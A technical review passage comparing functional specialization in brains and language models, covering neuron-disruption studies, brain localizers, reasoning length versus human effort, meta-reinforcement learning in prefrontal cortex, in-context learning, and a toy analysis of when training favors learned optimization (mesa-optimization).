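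The researchers then tested whether the neurons mattered by finding the important ones with one task, such as addition, and disrupting them while the model did a different task, such as predicting a program's output. The table shows the average loss of accuracy in percentage points.

| Source of the disrupted neurons | Loss on other tasks in the same domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
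| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |
| All pairs of tasks | 25.9 | 2.5 |

The figure of 25.9 depends heavily on formal reasoning, which accounts for about two thirds of the same-domain pairs. Weighting the four domains equally gives 19.1. The difference for social reasoning was not statistically significant on its own (p = 0.074).

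The disruption method also makes the losses look large. Han and colleagues gave each selected neuron the activity it would have had on the altered problem, which pushes the model toward the wrong answer. When they instead set the neurons to zero in one model, the loss for formal reasoning fell from 32.9 points to 6.2, and the loss for language from 19.6 to 8.5. The pattern across domains persisted, but these smaller losses are a fairer comparison with a brain lesion, which removes a signal without replacing it with a misleading one.

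Specialization was also strongest among the most important neurons. Overlap within domains was 5.4 times the overlap across domains for the top 0.05% of neurons, but only 1.4 times for the top 5%.

Social problems mention people and physical ones mention objects, so the researchers tested whether the groups reflect only vocabulary by running the same analysis on GPT-2, a much smaller and older model. GPT-2 got 77% of the language pairs right but 9% or fewer in each reasoning domain, because it tended to give the same answer to both versions of a problem. Its neurons separated language from everything else but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning, so the prompts alone do not produce the four groups.

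Grouping the tasks by similar wording also matched the domains less well, with agreement scores between 0.04 and 0.39. Format is harder to rule out, because seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template with two worked examples, which may explain some of their overlap.

If the groups are real, they are evidence that specialization does not require pressure to save energy, since nothing in the training of these models penalizes activity. Han and colleagues favor interference as the explanation.

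### Formal reasoning is not the same as demand

The MD network responds to difficulty in almost any kind of task, but the tasks that Han and colleagues assign to it all involve arithmetic, logic or code. A group of neurons that serves those three is specialized for formal reasoning, just as the language neurons are specialized for language. To resemble the MD network, the group would also have to respond to tasks such as remembering locations on a grid or suppressing the habit of reading a word, and none of the 46 tasks are of that kind.

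The match between formal reasoning and the MD network is doubtful for some of the 20 formal tasks. Four are logic problems, and Kean, Fedorenko and colleagues found that harder deductions did not raise MD activity. Han and colleagues acknowledge that many of their tasks have not been tested in brain-scanning studies.

The scoring method could not have found a general system. The two problems in a pair have about the same length and complexity, so a neuron whose activity tracks difficulty would respond equally to both and, like neuron C, score zero however much the model depended on it. The disruption test would also miss such neurons, because it was applied only to neurons with high scores, and swapping in the altered problem's activity would leave neuron C unchanged. Task variance, the measure that Yang and colleagues used for recurrent networks, had the same weakness.

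The scores also come only from the last token before the answer, so they miss neurons that contribute while the model processes the problem. The study is good evidence for specialized neurons, but it does not test for a system that every hard task recruits.

### Circuits with less overlap

An earlier study, *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025), found a much weaker division. In five models with 2 to 8 billion weights, the study compared five tasks that test the form of language, such as making a verb agree with its subject, with five that test its use, such as naming a country's capital or tracking which object is in which box.

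For each task, they looked for a circuit, a small set of connections that can do the task almost alone. To test a circuit, they fed every connection outside it activity from an altered problem. They measured the result as

$$F = \frac{m_C - m_\emptyset}{m - m_\emptyset},$$

where $m$ is the full model's score, $m_C$ is the score with only the circuit intact, and $m_\emptyset$ is the score when everything comes from the altered problem. If these are 0.8, 0.6 and −0.7, then $F = 1.3/1.5 \approx 0.87$. The researchers kept the smallest circuit that reached 0.85. Unlike disabling a few neurons, this shows that the circuit is enough for the task as well as necessary for it.

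The median overlap in connections was 15% between two form circuits, 11% between two use circuits, and 11% between one of each. On this measure the models have no unified language network, since two grammar circuits share only slightly more with each other than with a circuit for world knowledge. But when Hanna and colleagues ran each circuit on the other tasks, each kind of circuit did better on other tasks of its own kind, so circuits can evidently do similar work even when they share few connections.

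The two studies may disagree partly because they counted different numbers of components. Hanna's average circuit for a task contained between 0.7% and 3% of the model's connections, whereas Han and colleagues' main analysis used 0.1% of its neurons. When Han and colleagues widened their selection to 1%, the ratio of overlap within domains to overlap across them fell from 4.3 to 2.1. The comparison is rough, because connections are not neurons. Another explanation, from Han and colleagues, is that Hanna's language-use tasks mix kinds of reasoning that belong to different networks in the brain.

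Specialization also depends on how similar the tasks are, as in the vision and recurrent networks. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues studied 67 grammatical phenomena in seven models and found that different kinds of syntactic agreement use the same units (*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models*).

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting and Exploiting Functional Specialization in Multi-Head Attention under Multi-task Learning*, found a similar effect in small models trained further on five language tasks together. They removed the 30% of attention heads (parts that pass information between tokens) that mattered most for one task, then tested the models on that task and the others. Accuracy at judging whether a sentence answers a question fell from 90% to 58% without that task's own heads. It fell to 61% without the heads for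 judging whether one sentence follows from another, but only to 74% without the heads for judging whether a review is positive. The first two tasks both compare a pair of sentences, so it makes sense that they share heads.

### Localizers from brain research

Unlike circuit tracing, functional localization selects units by how active they are and tests afterward whether the network needs them. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) applied the standard language localizer to 18 models, keeping the units that responded most differently to sentences and nonwords. Disabling those units impaired the models' language. The same approach gave mixed results for mathematics and social reasoning.

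Hanna and colleagues dispute even the language result. Some neurons in these models are up to 20 times more active than others in the same layer, so they are likely to show a large difference in almost any contrast. Just rounding their values can wreck a model. A localizer might therefore pick out a few neurons that all of the model's abilities depend on, and disabling them would damage language along with everything else. To rule this out, researchers have to show that disabling the neurons damages language more than other abilities.

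Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, came closer to how neuroscientists define the MD network. Their demand localizer compared hard arithmetic problems with easy ones, and their social localizer was the usual one, which compares stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs. In each of 11 language models and five models that also process images, they set the 1% of units with the strongest response to zero. They then compared the damage with the effect of zeroing a random 1% of units or the 1% with the weakest response.

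Disabling the strongest units did no more harm than the controls. On one set of mathematics problems, disabling the weakest units did significantly more harm. On all three tests of social reasoning, the arithmetic units mattered more than the social units.

A general system would produce the last result, since units that respond to difficulty should matter for hard social problems as well as for arithmetic. But the arithmetic units were not reliably more important than random ones even for mathematics, so calling them a counterpart of the MD network would be a mistake. Jamaa and colleagues conclude that the method does not identify the units these abilities depend on. They also note that their hard and easy problems involved only addition and subtraction. A contrast within one kind of content cannot separate units that respond to difficulty from units that respond to larger numbers.

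### Specialization by design

In *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026) started with an existing model that processes images, sound and text. They arranged its units, which normally have no positions, on a single sheet, then trained the model further to make neighboring units respond alike while keeping its abilities. The training used no brain data.

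The researchers then applied localizers from brain research to the sheet. They measured selectivity as $d'$, the difference between the average responses to two conditions divided by the spread of the responses.

| Localizer | Contrast | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Language | sentences minus nonwords | 1.39 |
| Multiple demand | arithmetic problems minus questions about stories | 0.54 |
| Theory of mind | false beliefs minus false photographs | 0.15 |

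The language units were much more selective than the others, and the theory-of-mind units barely distinguished the two kinds of story. The demand contrast compares mathematics with stories, which differ in content as well as difficulty, so the resulting cluster may simply respond to numbers. Assem and colleagues used a similar contrast in the brain, but they also required a region to respond to harder memory and reasoning tasks. The clusters show only what training can produce with the smoothness rule, which encourages units with similar responses to gather in one place.

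Other designers build the division into the architecture. In *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* (2026), Badr AlKhamissi and a different group of colleagues pushed the experts of a mixture-of-experts model to specialize in the way brain networks do. According to Han and colleagues, the model reasoned as well as before and became easier to interpret and steer. Li and colleagues also found that sharpening specialization, by adjusting only each task's most important attention heads late in training, improved performance on several tasks at once. These results suggest that specialists are useful, but they do not show whether a model would develop them by itself.

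The closest equivalent to a demand system in an artificial network also depends partly on the network's design. *Brain-Like Processing Pathways Form in Models With Heterogeneous Experts* (2025) describes networks whose experts differ in complexity and that learn which experts to use for each task. With the most complex expert in every layer disabled, the network still did simple tasks accurately but did much worse on difficult ones. The same damage reduced a baseline model's performance to near chance on every task.

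This pattern resembles that of patients with damage to the MD network, who struggle with hard problems but usually manage easy ones. The engineers did not program the network to reserve its complex experts for hard tasks, so that allocation came from training. But they supplied experts of unequal power, and a hard task may simply need the larger one. In an ordinary language model, a demand system would have to form among units that start out equivalent.

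### Hard and easy problems in every domain

The test suggested for recurrent networks, which uses easy and hard versions of every kind of task, would also suit language models.

| Domain | Easy version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|
| Language | choose the verb after "the key" | choose the verb after "the key that the owners of the cabinets lost" |
| Formal reasoning | 12 + 5 | 368 + 247 − 514 |
| Physical reasoning | will one block on a desk fall? | will a stack of six uneven blocks fall? |
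| Social reasoning | where does Ali think the ball is? | where does Ali think Wei thinks the ball is? |
| Memory | recall the contents of one of two boxes | recall the contents of one of nine boxes |

Han and colleagues' set already contains sums with two numbers and sums with three, but they treated these as separate tasks and did not compare them. The easy prompts would need extra words to match the hard ones in length, because otherwise the test would find neurons that respond to length. The hard prompts must also be hard for the model, which the researchers could check from its errors or from the gap between its scores for right and wrong answers.

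Using half of the problems, the researchers would rank all neurons by how much their activity rises from easy to hard problems in each of the first four domains, and keep only those in the top 1% in all four. If the rankings were unrelated, a model with 2 million neurons would have on average $0.01^4 \times 2{,}000{,}000 = 0.02$ such neurons. Finding even a few hundred would therefore be striking, but it would not be enough, because the fragile neurons with huge activity could also appear on every list.

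The researchers would use the other half of the problems to find out what the neurons do. They would hold each neuron at its average activity on easy problems, a level that is normal for the model, and test every domain again, including memory, which was not used to select the neurons.

| Result of holding the neurons at the easy level | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Hard problems get worse in every domain, including memory, and easy ones do not | a counterpart of the MD network |
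| Only hard formal problems get worse | a specialist in formal reasoning |
| Easy and hard problems all get worse | neurons that the model needs for any output |
| Nothing gets worse | neurons that register difficulty without helping to deal with it |

In people, harder choices between word meanings raise activity mostly in language regions and much less in the MD network. If a model is organized like the brain, its general neurons should respond less to hard word meanings than to hard sums. If they responded as strongly to both, the model would have a general system, but one organized differently from the brain's.

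### Reasoning length and human effort

A standard language model does about the same amount of computation for every token, whether the problem is easy or hard, so it can do more only by producing more tokens. Reasoning models do this by writing out their reasoning before they answer. The length of this text is the closest behavioral counterpart to mental demand.

*Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) summarizes a 2025 study in which Andrea de Varda, Fedorenko and colleagues compared the length of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning with the time people needed for the same problems. Across seven kinds of reasoning task, the model produced longer reasoning on the problems that took people longer, both within each kind and between kinds. Five other models gave similar results.

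Arthur extended the comparison to problems that ask for the best explanation of an event. In one, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and by the end of the story he and others have had to pretend that something was part of the act. People chose whether the better explanation was that Alec jumped up in front of everyone or that his phone rang during a performance. Logic problems can look hard because of their form, so a model could learn to write more whenever it sees certain forms. Arthur argues that problems like Alec's have no such cue.

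In the experiment, 120 people each did 40 of 160 problems. Longer problems take longer to read, so Arthur removed the effect of length before comparing people with models. The remaining correlation between human response time and the length of a model's reasoning ranged from 0.23 to 0.55 across seven reasoning models. After allowing for noise in the human times, the best model accounted for about 35% of the variation that any model could explain.

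The models also made human-like mistakes. People solved 82.5% of the problems that DeepSeek-R1 got right, but only 47.8% of those it got wrong. Averaging over many attempts at each problem made the models match people more closely, as expected if a single attempt is as noisy as a single person's response time.

The evidence that reasoning training plays a special role is weaker. DeepSeek-V3, which did not have that training but was asked to think step by step, reached a correlation of 0.20, and the difference from DeepSeek-R1's 0.33 was not statistically reliable. The problems come from a public collection, so the models may have seen some of them before.

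Critics of the 2025 study doubt that the correlation reveals much about how models reason. Marin Dujmović, and separately Ivan Vankov and colleagues, questioned whether brains and models follow corresponding procedures. Yueqing Hu questioned whether the length of the text measures effort at all. Arthur mentions findings that support Hu's doubt, including one that meaningless filler tokens can improve a model's answers on some tasks. Arthur accepts that the correlation is no evidence of a shared mechanism but suggests that people and models may face similar constraints.

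Even if length measures effort, it does not show where in the model the effort occurs. A model that writes 2,000 tokens about a hard puzzle and 200 about an easy one may use the same specialized neurons for both, ten times as often for the hard one. The fMRI signal is ambiguous in the same way, but in a model researchers can separate longer work from more intense work by measuring each neuron's activity per token. If some neurons are more active per token on hard problems in every domain, researchers could hold them at their activity level for easy problems and see whether the model stops reasoning too early.

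## Prefrontal cortex as a learned learning algorithm

A language model's weights stay the same while it writes out its reasoning, so whatever it works out along the way exists only in its text and activity. *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (Wang et al., 2018) proposes that animals and people learn from rewards in a similar way. In this account, dopamine slowly adjusts the connections of a prefrontal network, and the network's changing activity then carries out a second, much faster learning procedure.

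In the standard theory, dopamine neurons signal a reward prediction error, the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected:

$$\delta = r - V, \qquad V \leftarrow V + \alpha\,\delta$$

Here $V$ is the expected reward, $r$ is the actual one, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate, which sets how far one outcome shifts the expectation. The same signal strengthens or weakens the connections that led to the action. Researchers call this model-free learning because it tracks which actions led to reward without knowledge of how the environment works.

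Two findings fit the theory badly. Prefrontal neurons also track recent actions and rewards and turn them into estimates of value, so activity there seems to carry out a complete learning procedure of its own. Dopamine signals can also reflect knowledge that model-free learning does not provide. In one experiment, monkeys looked at a target on the left or right of a screen. Only one side was rewarded, and the rewarded side switched occasionally. Once a monkey had experienced the change at one target, its dopamine neurons also responded differently to the other, although the monkey had not yet seen the new outcome there.

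Wang and colleagues explain both findings by proposing that the dopamine system trains the prefrontal network. They call the result meta-reinforcement learning and give three conditions for it. First, the network must be recurrent, so that its activity carries information forward in time, and its inputs must include recent actions and rewards. Second, model-free reinforcement learning must set the network's connections. Third, the network must be trained on a series of related tasks.

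### Learning with frozen weights

Their simplest demonstration uses a two-armed bandit, a choice between two actions that give a reward with different probabilities. On each trial, the network receives its previous action and the resulting reward as input. It outputs a probability for each action and an estimate of future reward. The two reward probabilities stay fixed within an episode of, say, 100 trials and change between episodes.

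During training, prediction errors adjust the weights. A fixed habit such as "choose left" earns nothing extra across episodes, because left is the better arm only half the time. Training can, however, improve how the network uses its recent actions and rewards. When tested on new bandits with its weights frozen, the network tried both arms and gradually settled on the better one, taking longer when the reward probabilities were 0.6 and 0.4 than when they were 0.25 and 0.75. Its efficiency rivaled that of standard algorithms written for the problem. Since no weight changed, the improvement within an episode had to come from the network's activity.

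A hand-built example shows how activity alone can learn. Suppose that one arm always pays with probability 0.75 and the other with probability 0.25, and that the network has a single memory unit $h$, which starts each episode at 0. Let $a$ be 1 for a left choice and −1 for a right one, and let $r$ be 1 for a reward and −1 for none. The unit follows a fixed rule:

$$h_t = h_{t-1} + a_t r_t, \qquad P(\text{left is better}) = \frac{3^{h}}{1 + 3^{h}}$$

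The 3 appears because each outcome is three times as likely if one arm is better as it is if the other one is.

| Trial | Choice | Outcome | $h$ | Probability that left is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left | reward | 1 | 0.75 |
| 2 | left | nothing | 0 | 0.50 |
| 3 | right | nothing | 1 | 0.75 |
| 4 | left | reward | 2 | 0.90 |
| 5 | left | reward | 3 | 0.96 |

Trial 3 raises the estimate for left even though the choice was right, because here a poor right arm implies a good left one. A learner that kept separate records for the two arms would miss this. A network trained on arms whose probabilities always summed to 1 learned to use this kind of relationship, and it found the better arm faster than a network trained on unrelated arms. The rule also needs the product of action and reward, the sort of combination that mixed selectivity supplies. Wang and colleagues found units in one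 of their networks that encoded this product, as prefrontal neurons do in monkeys on the same task.

The fast learning procedure can also differ from the slow one that created it. In a bandit task whose probabilities stay stable for 100 trials and then flip every 25, or the reverse, people learn faster during the unstable period. The network did the same with its weights frozen, and about 37% of its units tracked how unstable the task was. Its learning rate within an episode was orders of magnitude higher than the rate of 0.00005 used to train its weights.

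### Where the simulations match animals

In 1949 Harry Harlow gave monkeys a choice between two unfamiliar objects, one of which always hid food. After six trials, he replaced both objects. At first the monkeys needed several trials to find the right object in each pair. After enough pairs, they chose correctly from the second trial of each new pair. Wang and colleagues trained 50 networks on a version of the task with images on a simulated screen and got very similar learning curves. But the published curves average only the 14 networks that reached the best performance, so meeting the three conditions did not guarantee the full effect.

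Mice also learn to learn. *Complementary task representations in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (2022) describes mice that started each trial at one port and then chose between two others. They made fewer out-of-sequence pokes with each new problem, and they kept improving long after the first problem.

Another simulation used the two-step task, which tests whether a learner uses knowledge of how the task works. Each of two actions leads to its own usual state 80% of the time and to the other state otherwise, and the states give rewards at different rates, which change over time. Suppose an animal takes action 1, unexpectedly reaches state 2, and gets a reward. Model-free learning makes it repeat action 1, but an animal that knows the task should switch to action 2, which usually leads to state 2. Rats, people and the frozen network tend to switch. Although one network was trained with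 model-free learning, its prediction errors followed those of an algorithm that knows the task's structure ($r^2 = 0.89$) and were unrelated to those of a model-free algorithm.

These results match findings that were already known, and Wang and colleagues aimed only for qualitative agreement. They treated the whole prefrontal cortex as one network without specialized regions. Their account does make testable predictions. For example, interfering with dopamine during early training should prevent animals from developing knowledge-based choices in the two-step task.

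### Plasticity and activity in mice and rats

Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues (2023) came closest to testing this account directly, in *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex*. Mice licked left or right for water, and the better side changed every 60 to 80 trials without a signal. Over weeks, the mice learned to base their choices on recent rewards. Under this account, synaptic strengthening should matter while the mice learn this strategy, and neural activity should matter when they use it.

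To block the strengthening, the researchers put a light-sensitive inhibitor into neurons of the orbitofrontal cortex, the part of the prefrontal cortex above the eyes, and switched it on for three seconds after every choice. Over 30 sessions, five mice with the inhibitor learned the strategy more slowly than five without it. The same treatment made no detectable difference in five other mice that were already experts. But when the researchers silenced the region in about 13% of trials, expert mice largely stopped using reward history on those trials and fell back on a preference for one side.

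The results match the account's predictions, with some reservations. The null result came from only five mice, so a small effect could have been missed, and the inhibitor does not block every form of synaptic change. The mice also largely recovered their use of reward history on the trials after silencing, which should not have happened if the running record existed only in the region's activity. Hattori and colleagues think that other regions help to maintain the values, so the fast procedure is probably not confined to one region of cortex.

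The preprint *Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics* (Sun, Comrie and colleagues, 2026) describes how the fast procedure changed in four rats as they searched for food in a maze with three patches of two ports each. Returning to a port within a patch made a reward there less likely, and leaving for another patch restored the odds. On the first day, the rats mostly stayed in a patch until it stopped giving rewards. By days five to seven, they would leave the best patch, briefly visit a poorer one, and go back, even when they had just found food at the poorer one.

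The researchers recorded 70 to 500 neurons a day in the medial prefrontal cortex and decoded from them how much the rat stood to gain by switching patches. Early on, this value fell after a reward, as simple learning from outcomes would predict. Later, it rose even after a reward, because the patch was about to run down. In three of the four rats, the value also reset when the rat entered a patch, before any outcome arrived, as if the population tracked the patch's recovery. Single neurons encoded value about as strongly as before, so the change was in how the population moved from one state to the next. The study did not examine synapses, so any explanation of what reshaped these dynamics over the week is an inference.

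Neither study recorded from the core of the MD network. The human orbitofrontal cortex lies outside it, and researchers disagree about which human region matches the medial prefrontal cortex of a rat. The evidence supports fast learning in prefrontal activity, but it does not show that the MD network does this learning.

### Doubts about the role of dopamine

In this account, dopamine could both train the network and supply it with information about recent rewards. When rats choose between a small certain reward and a large risky one, blocking dopamine as a reward arrives makes them less likely to choose the lever that delivered it. Wang and colleagues reproduced this effect, usually attributed to synaptic changes, in a network with frozen weights by altering only the prediction error it received as an input.

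*Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference* (Blanco-Pozo, Akam and Walton, 2024) reports a different result in mice on a two-step task. Rewards strongly influenced the mice's next choices, but neither activating nor inhibiting dopamine neurons at the moment of the outcome affected later choices. This is evidence against dopamine carrying the reward information, at least in this task. The rest of the account could still be right, because the taste of the reward could carry the same information.

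In their alternative model, the cortex learns to track the hidden state of the task by predicting what it will observe next. Reward prediction errors train only the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help select actions. The prefrontal network would still learn quickly through its activity, but reward would not shape it. This changes the second of the three conditions and makes the brain more like a language model, which also learns by predicting its next input.

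### Is it learned optimization?

The 2020 post *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning*, on the forum LessWrong, introduced the account to people who work on AI safety. It summarized an interview in which Botvinick said that a system that meets the three conditions will inevitably develop a learning procedure of its own. Many readers took this as evidence for mesa-optimization. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, noted in the comments that before he objected, the post had been the most upvoted ever on the Alignment Forum, LessWrong's sister site for technical work.

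Shah objected that the result was "a clear consequence of basic RL theory" and should not have changed anyone's mind. Reinforcement learning searches for behavior that earns reward. Earning reward in a series of bandits requires using past outcomes, which the network receives as inputs, so any successful training run must produce a network that uses them. Evan Hubinger, the lead author of the paper that named mesa-optimization, agreed that the post was not new evidence for mesa-optimization, though he had upvoted the post.

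Shah is right about what the theory predicts. The theory does not predict that training will work, and training often works only partly, as the 14 networks out of 50 show. Nor does the theory specify how the trained network does the task, which is what matters for the definition.

Part of the dispute is over the word "learning", since a critic can say that the network merely conditions its choices on what it has observed. *Meta-learned models of cognition*, a research program built on the same idea, draws on a mathematical result that makes the two descriptions hard to separate. Training across tasks can produce a learning procedure that is optimal in the Bayesian sense, meaning that it updates its beliefs exactly as the evidence warrants. The memory unit in the table fits both descriptions, because it learns by calculating a probability from observations. Whether it searches does not depend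 on which description we use.

The trained network adds up evidence and chooses based on the total, without searching. This is enough to explain Wang's bandit results. In the basic network, activity determines the action probabilities directly, and the training algorithm uses the estimate of future reward, which does not rank the options. The two-step results look more like planning, but a network could produce them by tracking which state currently yields reward and applying a fixed link from that state to an action. Wang and colleagues have a good case that the trained network runs a reinforcement learning algorithm, since it explores, estimates value and adjusts its choices. This is a weaker claim than saying that it compares possible actions against an objective it represents.

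A newer model comes closer to the stronger claim. *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits* (Chen, Callaway and colleagues, 2026) combines meta-reinforcement learning with a theory of when further thought is worthwhile. Its recurrent network learns which computation to carry out next. In simple choice tasks, the network approximates the optimal procedure and reproduces activity recorded from the orbitofrontal cortex of macaques. It searches, though only among a few options, by evaluating them one at a time and stopping when further evaluation is not worthwhile. But Chen and colleagues designed the network to select computations, so it is weak evidence that ordinary training would produce one that does.

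### Learning within a prompt

Language models also learn with frozen weights, which researchers call in-context learning. Given the prompt "3 → 7, 5 → 11, 10 → 21, 6 →", a good model continues with 13, although nobody trained it on that list. The conditions resemble Wang's, except that the transformer, the type of network behind these models, has access to the whole prompt instead of carrying a running memory, and it is trained by prediction rather than reward.

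In one simplified case, researchers know what such a network can compute. Suppose each example pairs an input $x_i$ with an output $y_i$, and the hidden rule is $y = w \cdot x$. Gradient descent would start from $w = 0$ and take one step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared error on the examples. That step gives $w = \eta \sum_i y_i x_i$, so the prediction for a new input $x$ is

$$\hat{y} = \eta \sum_i y_i \,(x_i \cdot x).$$

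An attention layer without its usual normalization can compute exactly this sum. It compares the new input with each example's input and adds up the examples' outputs, weighting each by how well its input matches. In 2023 Johannes von Oswald and colleagues found that small transformers trained on such problems learn much the same calculation, and Arvind Mahankali and colleagues proved that a single step of gradient descent is the best possible solution for one such layer on random problems of this type.

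This comes closer to learned optimization than the bandits do, because the calculation lowers a specific error on the examples in the prompt. But one layer only evaluates a formula and never compares one candidate $w$ with another. A stack of layers that each took a further step would be more like search, though it is doubtful that large models do anything like this. Lingfeng Shen and colleagues reported that examples in a prompt and gradient descent on the same examples affect a pretrained language model differently, for instance in how much the order of the examples matters.

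### From stored solutions to a general procedure

A network can do well on its training tasks by storing their solutions and working out from the prompt which one applies, without learning a general procedure. In 2023 Allan Raventós and colleagues tested when a transformer does this. They trained small transformers on linear problems like the one above, drawn from a fixed pool of tasks, and varied the size of the pool.

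A one-dimensional case shows how the two strategies differ. Suppose the pool contains only the rules $w = 1$ and $w = -1$, and every example has $x = 1$ and noise with a variance of 0.25. The stored strategy weighs the two known rules against each other, while the general strategy assumes only that $w$ comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.

| Situation | True $w$ | Stored solutions predict | General procedure predicts |
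|---|---|---|---|
| Task from the pool, one example with $y = 0.6$ | 1 | 0.98 | 0.48 |
| New task, eight examples with an average $y$ of 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.19 |

The stored strategy performs best on the tasks in the pool but fails badly on the new one, where more examples only increase its confidence in the wrong rule.

With small pools of training tasks, the transformers behaved like the stored strategy and could not solve new tasks. Once the pool passed a threshold, their behavior matched the general procedure, and they solved new tasks about as well as possible. Yet the stored strategy is still the best one for a training pool of any size, so the general procedure is slightly worse on the data these networks were trained on. A likely reason for the change is that a larger pool has more solutions to store, while storing them helps less as the pool fills the range of possible rules. Louis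 Kirsch and colleagues had seen similar transitions in 2022 with image tasks, where they created more tasks by scrambling the images and labels. In that work, the outcome depended on the size of the network as well as the number of tasks.

Wang's networks passed a modest version of this test. In the simulation of monkeys choosing between two targets, training left out some ranges of payoff probabilities, and the network still matched its choices to the payoffs when tested on them. But the missing ranges lay between ranges used in training, so the network only had to interpolate.

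In 2025 Daniel Wurgaft and colleagues explained both strategies as a trade-off between accuracy and complexity, and their model predicted transformers' outputs almost perfectly throughout training. It also accounts for the reverse change, in which a network can acquire the general procedure early and then replace it with stored solutions as training on the same tasks continues. The time this takes grows faster than the number of tasks.

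## What the brain evidence implies for learned optimization

The small transformers in those experiments switched to a general procedure once their training included enough different tasks. Hubinger and colleagues had made a related prediction in 2019. They argued that the more varied an environment is, the more training will favor a model that searches for good actions itself. They used the human brain as an illustration, so evidence about how the brain divides its work can support or weaken their prediction.

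### Tuning in advance or searching on the spot

Hubinger and colleagues measure optimization power in bits, where one bit cuts the remaining options in half. Picking the best of 1,024 plans takes 10 bits, because halving 1,024 ten times leaves one. Training can do this work in advance by tuning a model's responses, or the trained model can do it on the spot by searching. Tic-tac-toe needs no search, because a few simple rules produce perfect play. Chess has far more positions than such rules can cover, and the best chess programs at the time of the paper combined a trained network with a search procedure written by programmers.

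The paper gives a formula for the best amount of search:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \left[\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x\right]$$

- $N$ is the number of different situations in the environment, each of which needs its own policy.
- $P$ is the optimization power that training applies, roughly in proportion to the number of training steps.
- $x$ is the number of bits that the trained model adds in each situation by searching.
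- $f(x)$ is the number of bits that training must spend to produce a model that can search that well.
- $x^*$ is the value of $x$ that gives each situation the most bits in total.

Training has to divide the remaining optimization power, $P - f(x)$, among all $N$ situations when it tunes the model, but the model can apply all of its own search to the situation it is in.

Suppose $P = 1000$ and $f(x) = 10x^2$. The total is highest at $x = N/20$, but $x$ cannot exceed 10, because at $x = 10$ building the search uses up the whole budget.

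| Situations ($N$) | Best $x$ | Bits of tuning per situation | Total bits per situation | Total without any search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 49.5 | 50.5 | 50 |
| 100 | 5 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 200 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 1 |

With 20 situations, search raises the total by only 1%, because there is enough training to tune the model for each one. With 200, search doubles the total. With more than 200, the best model uses the whole budget for search, and its advantage grows with the number of situations.

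Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model and admit that their definition of $N$ is vague. For example, it is unclear whether an environment with constant broad features and random details is more varied than one with two distinct kinds of situation. $P$ is also hard to define precisely. In the comments on the online version of *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, a reader asked how many times gradient descent halves anything, and suggested looking at the fraction of all possible weight settings that do at least as well as the trained network. On that measure, $P = 1000$ means that one setting in $2^{1000}$ does at least as well. Weights can take infinitely many values, so the measure is only a rough idea.

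### What specialists do to the formula

The formula assumes that every situation needs a completely different policy. Specialized brain regions are evidence against this assumption, because each one serves many related situations. For example, people see a new colleague's face using the same specialized regions they use for other faces.

Sharing of this kind can greatly change the answer. As an example not taken from the paper, suppose the 200 situations fall into 20 families of ten, and tuning for one member of a family works equally well for the other nine. Training then divides its budget among 20 families, so $N$ is effectively 20 and the best $x$ drops from 10 to 1. Each situation gets 50.5 bits instead of 10.

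Sharing is usually incomplete because members of a family differ in their details. Suppose that shared tuning can supply at most 30 bits to each situation. Twenty families then use 600 bits, leaving 400 for search, so $10x^2 = 400$ and $x \approx 6.3$. At that level, one more bit of search takes about 126 bits of training, while one more bit of tuning for each of the 200 situations would take 200, so search is the better use of training. The best model therefore combines specialists and search, which resembles the brain more than either extreme does. The numbers are arbitrary and illustrate only the direction of the effect.

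Another reader of the online version made the same objection, citing the early language model GPT-2. Because GPT-2 handles many tasks with one policy of predicting text, that reader expected more tasks to make general pretraining more worthwhile, which is the opposite of what the formula predicts. The domains that Han and colleagues found in larger models also look like families, but even within a domain the tasks did not share most of their important neurons, so the incomplete case is probably the realistic one.

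How to interpret the face region depends on which process counts as training. If childhood learning counts, training tuned the region. If evolution counts, the brain partly produced the region itself, through experience that the genome did not specify. The brain then appears to do much of its own optimization, as the formula predicts for varied environments. However, Hubinger and colleagues point out that evolution had a reason to favor this that gradient descent lacks. Evolution selects DNA, which specifies the brain only indirectly, so it has to compress the design, and a general method for finding good actions can replace many separate instructions. Gradient descent sets every weight directly, so it has no such bottleneck.

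### The price of search

The formula also treats the amount of optimization needed to build a search, $f(x)$, as independent of $N$. Hubinger and colleagues justify this by saying that search is a general method that looks much the same in every environment. A commenter objected that a useful search has to contain knowledge of its environment, or it will repeat work that training has already done. For example, finding the longest route through a road network is very hard in general but easy if every road is one-way and no route leads back to its start. A search that uses this shortcut works only on such networks. One coauthor conceded that the amount of optimization needed varies but expected environments to differ mainly in how much search they need.

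The argument that varied environments favor learned optimizers depends heavily on how f(x), the optimization power needed to find a learned optimizer of strength x, changes with the number of task types, N. Suppose $f(x) = Nx^2/2$, which equals $10x^2$ when $N$ is 20 but grows in proportion to $N$. Dividing by $N$ cancels the growth, and the best $x$ is 1 however varied the environment is. The brain evidence suggests that $f(x)$ grows with $N$, but less than proportionally. Many kinds of task activate the multiple-demand (MD) network, so some of the machinery is reusable. But people reason about falling blocks and false beliefs largely with other regions, so part of what it takes to solve a problem seems to be specific to the kind of problem.

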